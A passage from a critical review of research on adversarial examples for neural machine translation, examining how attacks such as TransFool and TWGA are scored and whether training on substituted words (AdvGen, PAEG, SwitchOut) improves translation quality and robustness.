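Zhang and colleagues also sent their altered sentences to two public translators, then translated the results back into Chinese with their own backward model. For sentences made against their Transformer, the round-trip score fell from 41.81 to 17.30 for Baidu and from 38.15 to 14.68 for Bing. The attack with random positions lowered the scores almost as far, to 19.64 and 17.13, although it had been much weaker against the model it was built for. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the altered text or the translation back into Chinese, and rather little from weaknesses found by the longer search. A control with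 randomly chosen replacements would show how much, but the online test had none.

In one of the two online examples, the altered Chinese sentence warns of disease outbreaks and adds, in Zhang and colleagues' translation, that "these patients may cause thousands of deaths". Bing's translation leaves out the patients and warns that the outbreaks can cause thousands of deaths. The paper lists this as a successful attack, although Bing's version makes better sense than the altered sentence. Zhang and colleagues call their examples highly readable, but they didn't ask readers to rate them.

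### Errors of the backward translator

A round trip uses two translation models, and either may cause an error in the final sentence. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* gives an example in which an attack replaces the Chinese word for "huge" with the word for "light". The attacked model translates the new sentence well, but the backward model translates that output badly, so the round-trip test would count this as a failure of the attacked model.

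Zhang and colleagues had tried to rule this out by using a very strong backward model. For Chinese, they fine-tuned it on the same test sets that they attacked, and it then scored 82.94 BLEU on them. Such a model can reconstruct the original sentences partly through memorisation, but it wasn't trained on the altered ones. Memorisation therefore raises the first similarity in the formula for E without raising the second, and it might even make the reconstruction of an altered sentence closer to the original sentence. For the other two languages, they fine-tuned the backward models on test sets from earlier years. The attack did about as well there, so memorisation can't be the main explanation for its success.

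The choice of backward model still affects which sentences the attack finds. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) ran Zhang and colleagues' attack on an English-German model with two backward models. With one, the success rate was 44.33% and the similarity between the original and altered sentences was 0.86. With the other, the success rate was 51.68% and the similarity was 0.81. They regard the effect as minor, but the success rate differed by about seven points even though the model under attack was the same.

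The doubly round-trip test adds a second journey that starts on the target side. Let m′ = f(x′) be the translation of the altered sentence and y the reference. The test translates each of them back into the source language and forward again, giving m̂′ = f(g(m′)) and ŷ = f(g(y)). The two relative losses are

$$d_{\text{src}} = 1 - \frac{s(x',\hat{x}')}{s(x,\hat{x})}, \qquad d_{\text{tgt}} = 1 - \frac{s(m',\hat{m}')}{s(y,\hat{y})}$$

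An example counts as authentic if d_src is above a threshold β and d_tgt is below a threshold γ. The limit on d_tgt is there because, if the backward model had mistranslated m′, translating its output forward again would probably not return m′. Suppose the source-side similarity is 0.60 for the original sentence and 0.24 for the altered one, so d_src is 0.6. If the round-trip similarity is 0.50 for the reference and 0.45 for m′, d_tgt is only 0.1, and the test attributes the source-side drop to the attacked model. If the similarity for m′ is instead 0.15, d_tgt is 0.7, and at a γ of 0.5 the test discards the example.

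In the paper's English-French experiment, the extra condition removed about 10% of the examples. This is at best a lower bound on the problem, because the filter can keep false examples as well as discard genuine ones. The paper acknowledges the second error, which can occur because the attacked model also performs the last step of the second journey and may fail there. For Chinese-English, the paper also set β at 0.01, so a loss of just over 1% on the first journey was enough to qualify.

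The second round trip doesn't solve the problem with synonyms. The German translation of "It rained weightily all night" is translated back into English as "It rained heavily all night", which is then translated into the same German sentence. Because this round trip reproduces the German exactly, the test accepts the example as genuine, although neither translator has made an error.

The paper's main evidence for the criterion is that a stricter γ selects more damaging examples. The attacked model averaged 11.2 BLEU on the examples without the second condition and 8.0 with γ at −10. But a d_tgt below −10 means that s(m′, m̂′) is more than 11 times s(y, ŷ). Similarity can't exceed 1, so s(y, ŷ) must be below 1/11, or about 9 BLEU. This setting therefore admits only sentences whose reference comes back from the round trip badly changed, whatever the attack does. Such references are probably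 hard for any translator to match, which could explain the lower score.

### Language-model embeddings and gradient projection

*TransFool* takes a different approach to keeping sentences natural, by making fluency and similarity part of what the attack optimises. It looks for the altered sentence that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 20\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + 1.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

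The first term is the average log probability of the reference words, so lowering it makes the reference less likely. The second is the average cosine distance between each original token and the token now in its place. The third is the average negative log probability of the altered sentence under a language model, which is high when the sentence is unlikely.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues measure the distances in the language model's embedding space because, they argue, a translator's embeddings are poor at showing which tokens are similar. They add a layer that converts the translator's embeddings into input for the language model, and train the layer and the language model together. The gradient of all three terms can then pass back to the translator's embeddings.

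Each round of the attack first moves all the token embeddings slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. The new vectors don't correspond to any token, so the second step, gradient projection, replaces each one with the vocabulary token whose language-model embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. Most vectors return to their original token, but a few have moved far enough to be closer to another. If the attack has already tried the resulting sentence, it continues from the unprojected vectors, so small movements can add up until a token changes. The attack stops when the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value, or after 500 rounds. Unlike AdvGen, it doesn't choose in advance which positions to change.

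The paper compares this with two earlier white-box attacks. One is Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack, and the other is an adapted version of Seq2Sick, which also projects gradients but uses the translator's embeddings. An attack succeeds if the translation loses more than half of its BLEU against the old reference. A sentence encoder measures the similarity between the original and altered source. Perplexity shows how hard the language model GPT-2 finds it to predict the words of the altered sentence, so lower is better. These are the English-French results for Marian, a widely used family of translation models:

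| Attack | Success (%) | Tokens changed (%) | Similarity: all / successes | Perplexity: all / successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | **69.38** | **13.91** | **0.85 / 0.83** | 182 / **230** |
| Nearest neighbours | 36.53 | 19.15 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 390 / 747 |
| Seq2Sick | 27.01 | 13.97 | 0.75 / 0.56 | **175** / 649 |

The figures for successful attacks are more useful, since a failed attack may have left the sentence almost unchanged. Seq2Sick has the lowest perplexity over all sentences, but the sentences from its successful attacks are barely recognisable. The sentences from TransFool's successful attacks are nearly as similar to the originals as those from its failed ones. TransFool's success rate ranged from 57.50% to 73.82% across three target languages and two translation models.

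Much of the gain in similarity seems to come from the language-model embeddings. Without them, and with other settings adjusted to give about the same success rate, TransFool's similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues gave the same embeddings to the nearest-neighbour attack, its similarity rose from 0.82 to 0.85 and its perplexity fell from 376 to 247, but its success rate fell from 36.65% to 32.13%. The embeddings improve the trade-off between sentence quality and success rate but don't remove it. Fine-tuning the language model on text like the test sentences also lowered both TransFool's perplexity, from 177 to 152, and its success rate, from 69.48% to 61.14%.

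A similarity of 0.85 doesn't establish that the meaning survived, because Chiang and Lee got scores above 0.80 from such an encoder after replacing words at random. Human raters gave TransFool's sentences more modest scores, averaging 67.8 out of 100 for similarity to the original and 66.4 for fluency, both higher than for the other two attacks. Under the raters' guide, that similarity score means that two sentences are roughly equivalent but may differ in some details. The sample was 90 sentences, with two raters for each survey. Sadrizadeh and colleagues kept only sentences whose two scores were less than 30 points apart, so the averages leave out the sentences on which raters disagreed most.

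One of the paper's examples shows what "some details" can mean. The attack replaces "Oregon" with "Quebec" in "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers". The new source is fluent, but its meaning has changed, so a reference translation about Oregon no longer matches it. The French translation still contains a real error, because it mentions Quebec but leaves out that Quebec is the most eager.

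In other examples it is hard to find any failure. In one sentence, TransFool changed an "outdated" system for funding roads into a "clearer" one, a "controversial" attempt into an "unjustified" one, and state planning offices into city ones. The German translation follows every change correctly. In another sentence, changing "planners are experimenting" to "planners were experimenting" led to a better German phrase for "choices". The reference translation, written for the original sentence, doesn't use that phrase and is in the present tense, so the new translation can get a lower BLEU score even though it is better.

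Some changes in a translation merely reflect changes in the source, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues checked in two ways whether the translator had really failed. First, they translated sentences and then translated the results back, using BLEURT, a network trained to predict human judgements of text quality, to compare each sentence with its returned version. The similarity was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the altered ones. This drop of about a tenth indicates some real damage, but far less than the halved BLEU scores suggest. Second, they used BLEURT to compare the original and altered sources, which had a similarity of 0.66, and their translations, which had a similarity of 0.49, so the translations had changed more than the sources.

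The second check is more convincing. They showed raters an altered English sentence with either the original French reference or the model's new translation, and asked whether the French was a good translation of the English. Michel and colleagues' ratings lacked this bilingual comparison. For successful attacks, the reference scored higher on average than the model's translation, even though it was a human translation of a slightly different sentence. The raters agreed less here than in the other surveys, with a correlation of 0.40 on the references, compared with 0.79 or more when they judged the similarity of altered sentences in a single language.

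TransFool also works without the attacked model's gradients. It uses another translation model's gradients instead and queries the attacked model only to check the BLEU score. Against mBART50, a translation model for 50 languages, it succeeded on 70.19% of English-French sentences with 27 queries each. Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 56.21% with 1,423 queries each, and it changed 31% of the tokens, compared with TransFool's 17%. In one sentence, their attack changed children affected by AIDS to children affected by "CPR_mannequins".

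Sentences made with the gradients of an English-German model also succeeded against an English-French model in 60.53% of cases. The paper concludes that translation models share failure modes across languages. But as with Zou and colleagues' agents, if an attack changes a name or tense, even a correct translation scores lower against the old reference, whatever the target language. Some of this transfer may therefore not come from translation errors.

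### Protecting the targeted word

The attacks described so far are meant to spoil a whole translation. A targeted attack is aimed at one word, which makes it easier to define a failure. Some targeted attacks are designed to make a chosen word appear in the output, and others to make a word in the reference translation disappear from it. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* objects that an attack can do either by editing the corresponding word in the source. If an attack deletes "working" from the English sentence, a correct Chinese translation should no longer contain the word for "working".

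To find out how often this happens, the paper reran earlier attacks on an English-Chinese Transformer and checked the results against a bilingual dictionary. For an inserted word, it counted an example as invalid if a dictionary translation of the word appeared in the altered source but not in the original. For a removed word, it counted an example as invalid if a dictionary translation appeared in the original source but not in the altered one. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

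| Aim | Attack | Success (%) | Invalid among successes (%) | Success without invalid examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17 | 44.22 | 33.0 |
| Remove a word | Random replacement of 30% of tokens | 53.89 | 64.05 | 19.4 |
| Remove a word | White-box TextFooler | 84.64 | 60.84 | **33.1** |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59 | 67.71 | 14.7 |

Most of the reported successes in removing words were therefore false. Random replacement even did better than Targeted Flips, a gradient-based attack, both before and after the correction. These shares are approximate because they rely on a dictionary. The dictionary check wrongly rejects edits that replace the source word with a synonym missing from the dictionary, and it fails to detect edits elsewhere in the sentence that give the word a new sense.

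The paper fixes this by forbidding any change to the targeted word in the source. The attack may edit only the words around it and must make all of the word's dictionary translations disappear from the output, since a word can have several correct translations. The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, because in a jumble of words the targeted word may have no definite meaning to translate.

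Under these rules, random replacement succeeded against the Transformer in 10.60% of cases, white-box TextFooler in 32.79%, Targeted Flips in 34.47% and Seq2Sick in 47.19%. The paper's own attack, TWGA, succeeded in 72.91%. It keeps a table with a probability for every vocabulary token at every source position and adjusts the table by gradient descent, leaving the targeted word's row fixed. It then draws up to 100 sentences from the table, stopping when one works.

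The rule removes the most obvious kind of invalid example. It needs no reference translations, so the paper could test TWGA on 53,834 further cases, and the attack succeeded on 57.87% of them. But the rule can still count a correct translation as a successful attack, because the translator may express the targeted word in a way that the dictionary doesn't list. For example, "She is working" can become a Chinese sentence with "shangban", which means being at work. The attack would then count as successful if the dictionary gives only other words for "working".

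The requirement that sentences be meaningful is also only partly enforced. TWGA's two language models make nonsense less likely, but a nonsensical sentence that passes them can still count as a success. In the human ratings, only about a third of its sentences reached the top category. If this share held for all its successes, TWGA would produce a fully meaningful adversarial example for about a quarter of its inputs instead of nearly three quarters.

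### What each study measured

TransFool's 69% and TWGA's 73% measure different outcomes. The first is the share of translations that lost more than half their BLEU, and the second is the share in which a single word went missing. The studies also differ in what they compare the new translation with and in how they check the altered source.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Standard of comparison | Human judgement of the altered source |
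|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | BLEU falls | old reference | similarity in meaning |
| Zhang and colleagues | the sentence returns damaged | altered source | none |
| *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* | the same, unless the backward model seems to blame | altered source, plus a second round trip | none |
| Sadrizadeh and colleagues | BLEU falls by more than half | old reference | similarity, fluency, fit with the old reference |
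| *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* | every listed translation of one word is missing | dictionary | meaningfulness |

The Quebec sentence would fare differently under each of these standards. Its translation correctly names Quebec but wrongly omits "most eager". A comparison with the old reference penalises both the changed place name and the omission. A round trip should penalise only the omission, if the backward translator works properly. A targeted test that protects "eager" would also find the omission and ignore Quebec, but one that protects "Oregon" would not allow the substitution. A bilingual rater would mark down the new translation for the omission and the old reference for naming the wrong place.

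## Training experiments with substituted sentences

Training experiments can use a clean test set, whose sentences are unaltered, so every reference is still a correct translation of its source. This avoids some of the problems of scoring attacks. If training on substituted sentences raises a model's BLEU score on such a set, the model has become better at translating ordinary text, at least by that measure, even if the training sentences were odd.

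### AdvGen's gains on ordinary text

Cheng and colleagues trained on 1.2 million sentence pairs for Chinese-English and 4.5 million for English-German. The paper reports a separate score for each of the five sets, and the average below is calculated from those scores.

| Task | Transformer | With AdvGen | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, validation set | 44.59 | 46.95 | 2.36 |
| Chinese-English, average of five test sets | 42.75 | 44.98 | 2.23 |
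| English-German, smaller model | 27.30 | 28.34 | 1.04 |
| English-German, larger model | 28.40 | 30.01 | 1.61 |

Cheng and colleagues tuned AdvGen's settings on the Chinese-English validation set, but the gain on the test sets is almost as large as on the validation set, so tuning doesn't explain the gain. Each score comes from a single trained model, so some of the smaller differences below could be due to random variation between training runs.

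Back-translation uses a reverse model to translate extra target-language text into the source language, which produces new sentence pairs. With 1.2 million extra English sentences, it averaged 44.87 on the same five test sets, slightly less than AdvGen without any extra text. Combining the two methods raised the average to 46.55, so their gains are mostly additive.

### Where the gain comes from

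In an ablation on the Chinese-English validation set, Cheng and colleagues trained versions of the model with parts of the method left out.

| Source words replaced | Decoder-input words replaced | Language-model losses | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 44.59 |
| no | no | yes | 45.08 |
| yes | no | yes | 45.23 |
| no | yes | yes | 46.26 |
| yes | yes | no | 46.61 |
| yes | yes | yes | **46.95** |

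The model with only the language-model losses scores 45.08. Replacing source words adds 0.15 points, replacing words in the decoder input adds 1.18, and doing both adds 1.87. The paper's text gives 1.87 as the drop from leaving out the decoder-input replacements, but according to its table that drop is 46.95 − 45.23 = 1.72, and 1.87 is the drop from leaving out both kinds.

Replacing words in the decoder input therefore produces nearly two thirds of the gain by itself. Cheng and colleagues present these replacements as a defence against altered source sentences, but the run that tested them alone left every source sentence intact. AdvGen had to choose the decoder positions at random in that run, because there were no changed source words to guide the choice.

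The difference is probably because a wrong word in the source can make the reference translation incorrect, while one in the decoder input does not.

Replacing source words adds 0.69 points when the decoder input is altered too, about half a point more than it adds alone. When the preceding target words are unreliable, the decoder may have to rely more on the source and so benefit more from variety there. But each setting was run only once, so the difference could also be chance.

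The results for different replacement ratios show the same contrast between the two sides:

| Share of decoder-input words replaced | Source 0 | Source 0.25 | Source 0.50 | Source 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.59 | 45.23 | 44.25 | 44.18 |
| 0.25 | 46.19 | 46.72 | 45.34 | 44.98 |
| 0.50 | 46.26 | **46.95** | 45.39 | 45.35 |
| 0.75 | 46.14 | 46.52 | 45.94 | 45.37 |

Cheng and colleagues describe performance as relatively insensitive to the ratios of words replaced, but say larger source ratios seem damaging. The insensitivity holds for the decoder input, where replacing three quarters of the words with AdvGen gives almost the same score as replacing a quarter when the source is intact. But raising the source ratio from 0.25 to 0.50, with the decoder ratio at 0.50, lowers the score by 1.56 points. When the decoder input is intact, the model scores below the ordinary Transformer at source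 ratios of 0.50 and 0.75.

The two high source ratios probably do more harm than this table shows. The 44.59 in the corner is the score of a model without the language-model losses, while 45.23 and 46.26 are the ablation's scores with them. If the other cells also include those losses, the right baseline is 45.08, and the two high source ratios lower the score by 0.83 and 0.90 points.

False references are one explanation for this harm. Another is that replacing half the words in a source sentence removes much of the information the model needs to predict the reference, which might hurt training even if none of the new words contradicted the reference.

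### False words and missing words

Training experiments by Michel and colleagues help separate these explanations. They trained word-based LSTM translators on between 114,000 and 220,000 sentence pairs and made three replacements in each source sentence. The altered sentences supplied all of the training loss in one version and half of it in the other. The table gives the French-English results. The last column is the relative fall in chrF when an attack swaps letters in the source.

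| Replacements in training | Share of the loss | chrF on clean text | Loss under letter swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.67 | 23.60 |
| Any word | 1 | 53.39 | 25.67 |
| Letter swaps | 1 | 55.60 | **15.72** |
| Any word | 0.5 | 55.55 | 24.92 |
| Letter swaps | 0.5 | **55.88** | 16.08 |

Training only on unrestricted substitutions lowered chrF by 2.28 points in French, 3.15 in German and 2.83 in Czech. Training only on letter swaps also left out clean sentences but barely lowered chrF, so the lack of clean sentences can't explain these drops. When the original sentences supplied half of the training loss, unrestricted substitutions lowered chrF by only 0.12 points in French, 0.70 in German and 0.53 in Czech.

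Michel and colleagues attribute the damage to references that no longer translate the altered sentences, and they conclude that it is better to train on attacks that preserve meaning. Letter swaps preserve meaning for a human reader, who recognises "Puorquoi" as "Pourquoi". But their word-based translator receives only the unknown-word symbol in place of "Puorquoi", so a letter swap hides the word from the model.

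Hiding three words did little harm to the training, while replacing them with other words did a good deal more. Both methods remove the original words, so this supports the explanation that unrestricted substitutions do harm by adding false information. But it doesn't show that a model learns more from a synonym than from a hidden word.

The same interpretation applies to the robustness results. Training on letter swaps cut the damage from letter swaps by about a third, but this translator received the same unknown-word symbol in the test sentences as in the training sentences. Training on unrestricted substitutions left the model slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps than ordinary training did, in all three languages and with both loss mixtures.

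Michel and colleagues used nearest-neighbour substitutions as an attack but did not train on them. Training on them would have been the most informative experiment for AdvGen, because the substitutes are real words that are often related to the original and often wrong.

### A backward model as a restraint

In *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021) compared training on nearest-neighbour replacements with training on replacements chosen by an attack. A second model, which translates in the opposite direction, constrains the attack.

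The two models share one table of embeddings for the source language. The forward model uses it for its input, and the backward model uses it to produce its output. The attack freezes everything else in both models and adjusts the table to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backward}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.8$$

The first term favours embeddings that make the forward model fail. The second penalises embeddings that stop the backward model from producing the right source sentence. Let E(s) be the old embedding of a subword s and E′(s) the adjusted one. The replacement for s is the other subword whose old embedding is closest in direction to the adjusted one:

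$$s' = \arg\max_{v \ne s}\; \cos\big(E'(s),\, E(v)\big)$$

Each subword has a 30% chance of being changed. Four fifths of the changes are replacements and the rest are deletions. The forward model then trains on the altered sentences with their original references.

A trial on Chinese and English suggests that the restraint has some effect. After 20 rounds of the attack, the forward model's BLEU fell from 22.8 to 0.3, while the backward model's fell only from 36.0 to 33.5. This doesn't establish that the replacements preserve meaning, because the backward model works entirely with the adjusted embeddings, while the formula compares an adjusted embedding with the old ones. Tan and colleagues also didn't ask readers to judge the sentences.

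To test robustness, they replaced up to 30% of the subwords in the test sentences with their nearest neighbours and measured what share of its clean BLEU score each model lost. These are the losses at 30%:

| Training | Chinese-English | German-English | French-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 25% | 44% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered sentences | 21% | 44% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned with nearest neighbours | 15% | 40% | 46% |
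| Fine-tuned with the restrained attack | **12%** | **37%** | **45%** |

Extra training text alone accounts for 4 of the 13 percentage points in the Chinese-English drop from 25% to 12%, because all the fine-tuned models trained on a validation set that the pretrained model had not used. Nearest-neighbour replacement accounts for another 6 points, and the restrained attack for the last 3. In French-English, the attack adds only 1 point beyond nearest-neighbour replacement.

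Tan and colleagues report that their method was more robust for every language, type of noise and score, but their results on COMET, a neural network that scores translations, are less uniform. For German-English with 10% of the subwords replaced, the model trained with the restrained attack lost 71% of its COMET score, while the nearest-neighbour model lost 68%.

It is also unclear how much the backward model contributes. Tan and colleagues tested no version of the attack without it, and the weight λ hardly mattered. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the attack sixteen times as strong relative to the restraint, but changed BLEU by at most 0.3 points in tests with two variants of the method. One possible reason is that the attack moves the embeddings very little, since the learning rate was small. The formula must pick a different subword, so if E′(s) is almost the same as E(s), it picks an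 ordinary nearest neighbour.

Relative losses can also be misleading, because each model's loss is a share of its own score on clean text. A model that falls from 20 to 17.6 BLEU has lost 12%, and one that falls from 23 to 19.6 has lost 15%, but the second still translates the noisy text better.

### Replacing whole phrases

Wan and colleagues designed PAEG, the successor to AdvGen, to improve the training sentences by replacing phrases as units. For a two-word phrase such as "hot dog", BERT proposes 10 words for each position, which gives 100 combinations. PAEG keeps only the combinations in a phrase dictionary, which has 1.2 million entries for Chinese. It averages the embeddings and gradients of the words in each phrase, then chooses among the remaining phrases by the cosine, much as AdvGen does for single words.

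PAEG also differs from AdvGen in how it chooses source positions. AdvGen picks them at random, while PAEG picks those with the largest gradients. Gradient size reflects how sensitive the model is to a change at that position, which the cosine does not measure. In Wan and colleagues' tests, this choice raised BLEU by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The full method adds training sentences produced by attacking translation in the opposite direction.

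On Chinese-English, PAEG averaged 43.46 BLEU over six sets, compared with 42.60 for Wan and colleagues' reimplementation of AdvGen and 41.09 for a Transformer trained without substitutions. On German-English, where the training data was a much smaller collection of talks, the scores were 35.65, 35.25 and 34.20, in the same order. These runs are also a partial replication of AdvGen by a different team. On the five Chinese-English sets that both papers use, AdvGen gained an average of 1.62 points in Wan and colleagues' runs and 2.34 in the original paper.

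The English-German comparison adds nothing to the replication, because Wan and colleagues probably took the scores for AdvGen (30.01) and the Transformer (28.40) from the AdvGen paper. The scores are identical to those in that paper, even though Wan and colleagues list different replacement ratios. PAEG scored 30.49.

In Wan and colleagues' ablation, single-word replacements improved the translation model, though less than the full method did. Without phrase-level substitution or the sentences from the opposite direction, the Chinese-English average fell from 43.24 to 41.96, which is still 0.87 above the model without substitutions. The ablation therefore does not show the harm that the paper argues improper word substitutions can sometimes cause.

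Phrases may not account for the whole difference of 1.28 points either. In discussing this result, Wan and colleagues describe the single words as random picks from the top 10 candidates. If so, the ablation removed gradient-based word selection as well as phrases. AdvGen, which replaces single words but uses the gradient, scored 42.60 in the same set of experiments. The phrase-level method without the opposite direction scored only 0.64 higher, and it had the advantage of candidates from BERT, which was trained on far more text than AdvGen's language models.

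PAEG may help with phrases in particular. Compared with word-level substitution, it raised the share of correct three-word sequences in the translations by 1.16 percentage points and the share of correct single words by only 0.22. Wan and colleagues also say phrase-level substitution makes the training sentences more fluent, which is plausible, but they have no reader ratings to confirm it.

### Random words as a control

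All these methods go to some trouble to choose their replacements. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *SwitchOut*, go to none. They replace words with others drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so "The dog sleeps" could become "The parliament sleeps". The method first draws a number n between 0 and the sentence length, with probability proportional to

$$e^{-n/\tau}$$

and then replaces each word with probability n divided by the length. If τ is 1, about 63% of long sentences stay unchanged and another 23% lose one word on average.

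SwitchOut can alter the target sentence as well. Unlike AdvGen, it then also changes the words that the model has to predict, so part of what the model learns to write is deliberately wrong. For target-side replacement, Wang and colleagues used an existing method called RAML, which in effect does the same thing. They trained every model several times and reported the median score:

| Random replacements | English-German | German-English | English-Vietnamese |
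|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.73 | 29.81 | 27.97 |
| Source only | 22.78 | 29.94 | 28.67 |
| Target only | 22.83 | 30.66 | 28.88 |
| Both | **23.13** | **30.98** | **29.09** |

Replacing target words with random ones raised scores by about a point in each language pair, which counts against the view that training pairs must be valid. A few invalid pairs evidently don't prevent a gain if they are mixed with enough valid ones. Randomness may help because the errors don't repeat one mistake, whereas an attack that searches for a high loss could keep making the same kind of error, such as replacing words with their opposites.

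Both papers that trained AdvGen also trained SwitchOut:

| Experiment | No substitution | SwitchOut | AdvGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGen paper, Chinese-English, five test sets | 42.75 | 43.87 | 44.98 |
| PAEG paper, Chinese-English, six sets | 41.09 | 41.67 | 42.60 |
| PAEG paper, German-English | 34.20 | 34.83 | 35.25 |

In three comparisons, random replacement achieved 50%, 38% and 60% of AdvGen's gain. AdvGen's larger gains don't show that the gradient made the difference, because the methods also differ in other ways. AdvGen takes likely words from a language model, leaves the words to be predicted unchanged and replaces up to half of the decoder input. Neither paper includes a proper control, which would put random words, or random picks from the same 10 candidates, into AdvGen's positions at AdvGen's replacement ratios.

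Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, come closer to a fair test of random words, although their adversarial method moves each embedding a fixed distance along the gradient instead of replacing words as AdvGen does. They make random replacements only in the source and the decoder input, so the words to be predicted stay correct. "Similar words" in the table are also drawn at random, but words with similar embeddings are more likely to be chosen. The first three columns give average BLEU over seven English-German test sets. The last column shows how the larger model performs when a tenth of the source words in those sets are replaced at random.

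| Training | Smaller model | Larger model | Extra back-translated data | Larger model, noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.59 | 26.88 | 29.02 | 17.80 |
| Random words | 26.61 | **27.57** | **29.73** | 18.93 |
| Similar words | 26.66 | 27.37 | 29.43 | **23.13** |
| Gradient on embeddings | **26.72** | 27.34 | 29.43 | 18.08 |

With the larger model, substituting random words worked at least as well on clean text as the gradient method, which trained at a third of the speed. With only 160,000 training pairs, the gradient method scored higher, with 36.09 BLEU against 35.53 for random words. Takase and Kiyono then gave the simpler methods twice as many updates to make the training times roughly equal. Random words combined with word dropout, which blanks out some embeddings, reached 36.20 BLEU. They don't report results for an ordinary model trained for twice as many updates, so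 some of that improvement may come from the extra training.

This study's results also differ from AdvGen's ablation, where replacing words in the decoder input gained more than a point. For the larger model, random words in the decoder input alone gained nothing (26.89), random words in the source alone gained 0.39 points, and using both gained 0.69. For the smaller model, source replacements lowered the score by 0.21 and decoder replacements left it about the same.

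The difference may come from the share of words replaced, since Takase and Kiyono replaced at most about 10% and AdvGen replaced half. AdvGen's plausible words may also train the decoder better than random ones, or the result may depend on the language pair and the amount of data. Only one set of Chinese-English runs supports the finding that most of the gain comes from the decoder input.

More recently, *From Scarcity to Efficiency* (Oduwole, Olajide and colleagues, 2025) tested random replacement on very small datasets. It applied SwitchOut to mBART, a pretrained multilingual model, for translation from English or French into six African languages. At the best setting for each language, BLEU rose from 5.10 to 9.65 for Hausa and from 4.14 to 10.19 for Setswana, but fell from 25.80 to 25.74 for Swahili, which had the most data (about 31,000 sentence pairs). The abstract claims an improvement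 of at least 25% in all six languages, but this is wrong for Swahili.

The other gains are also hard to interpret, because the scores vary erratically. For Hausa, replacement rates of 10%, 20% and 30% gave scores of 6.08, 2.75 and 8.37, even though each is an average of three runs. Picking the best of ten settings from such results exaggerates the benefit. The models also trained on the altered sentences in addition to the originals, so they may have trained for longer.

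Oduwole and colleagues got their best SwitchOut results for Yoruba and Fon when they took the replacement words from a different language. Such sentences can't be natural in any of the three senses, so the quality of the substitutions can't be what helped those models. With so little data, almost any variation may stop a large model from memorising its training sentences.

### Noise that resembles the training

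Researchers also claim that these methods make translation models more robust to noisy input. Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing up to 15% of the words in the Chinese-English validation set. They compared AdvGen with ordinary training and with adversarial stability training, an earlier method whose word-level noise doesn't depend on the translation model's gradient.

| Share of words replaced | 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
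|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 |
| Adversarial stability training | 45.78 | 42.90 | 40.58 | 38.46 |
| AdvGen | **46.95** | **44.20** | **41.71** | **39.89** |

AdvGen's lead over the Transformer grows from 2.36 points on clean text to 4.18 at the highest noise level. Its lead over stability training grows much less, from 1.17 to 1.43. Stability training therefore provides most of the added robustness without using the translator's gradient to choose the words.

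Cheng and colleagues tested AdvGen on noise close to its training noise. They made the test sentences by replacing words with others that had similar embeddings and used a bidirectional language model to select among the results. AdvGen's candidate replacements also come from such a model. Michel and colleagues trained and tested on letter swaps, and Tan and colleagues made their noisy test sentences the same way as the training sentences for their nearest-neighbour model. Good results on such tests show that a model has learned to handle a particular kind of edit, but they may be weak evidence that it can handle other kinds.

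Similarity between training and test noise doesn't fully explain these results, though. Takase and Kiyono's noisy test used uniformly random replacements, yet training on similar words gave 23.13 BLEU and training on uniformly random words only 18.93. They don't explain this difference. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training with the restrained attack generally gave higher BLEU than nearest-neighbour training, even on nearest-neighbour noise. PAEG also outperformed AdvGen under several kinds of noise, including random words, changes of word order and synonyms, but part of its lead was already present on clean text.

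A more basic problem is that these tests, like the attack experiments, compare the translation of a noisy sentence with the reference for the original sentence, so translating a changed word correctly lowers the score. Training on altered sentences with the original references teaches a model to produce the original translation despite the change, and the tests reward this. Some of the measured robustness may therefore be a tendency to ignore unexpected words in the source.

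Cheng and colleagues' second measure has this weakness in a stronger form. It compares a model's translations of noisy sentences with its own translations of the clean ones. At 15% noise, the BLEU score between the two was 60.70 for AdvGen and 52.50 for the Transformer. Such stability is desirable when the noise replaces a word with a synonym, but the translation should change when the noise alters the meaning, for example by changing the day of a meeting.

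Naturally noisy text would be a better test. It contains misspellings, grammatical errors, slang and odd punctuation, few of which look like the replacements in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues mention a dataset of noisy text collected for this purpose but leave experiments on such text for future work, and Tan and colleagues do the same for natural noise in general. Using natural text would also remove much of the doubt about the references, because a person who makes a typing error still intends a particular meaning, which a translator can use to write the reference.

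## Training on mixtures of word embeddings

In *AdvAug*, the 2020 successor to AdvGen, Cheng and colleagues call AdvGen's sentences "unnatural" and "suboptimal for learning robust NMT models". The paper tests the second claim by training translation models and comparing their BLEU scores, but it reports no measurement of naturalness by readers or a language model. The first claim is plausible because AdvGen's design allows clashes and changes of meaning, but a higher BLEU score can't confirm it. AdvAug doesn't make the sentences more natural either, since it averages the embeddings of altered sentences and the resulting vectors don't correspond to any sentence.

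### Averaging two altered sentences

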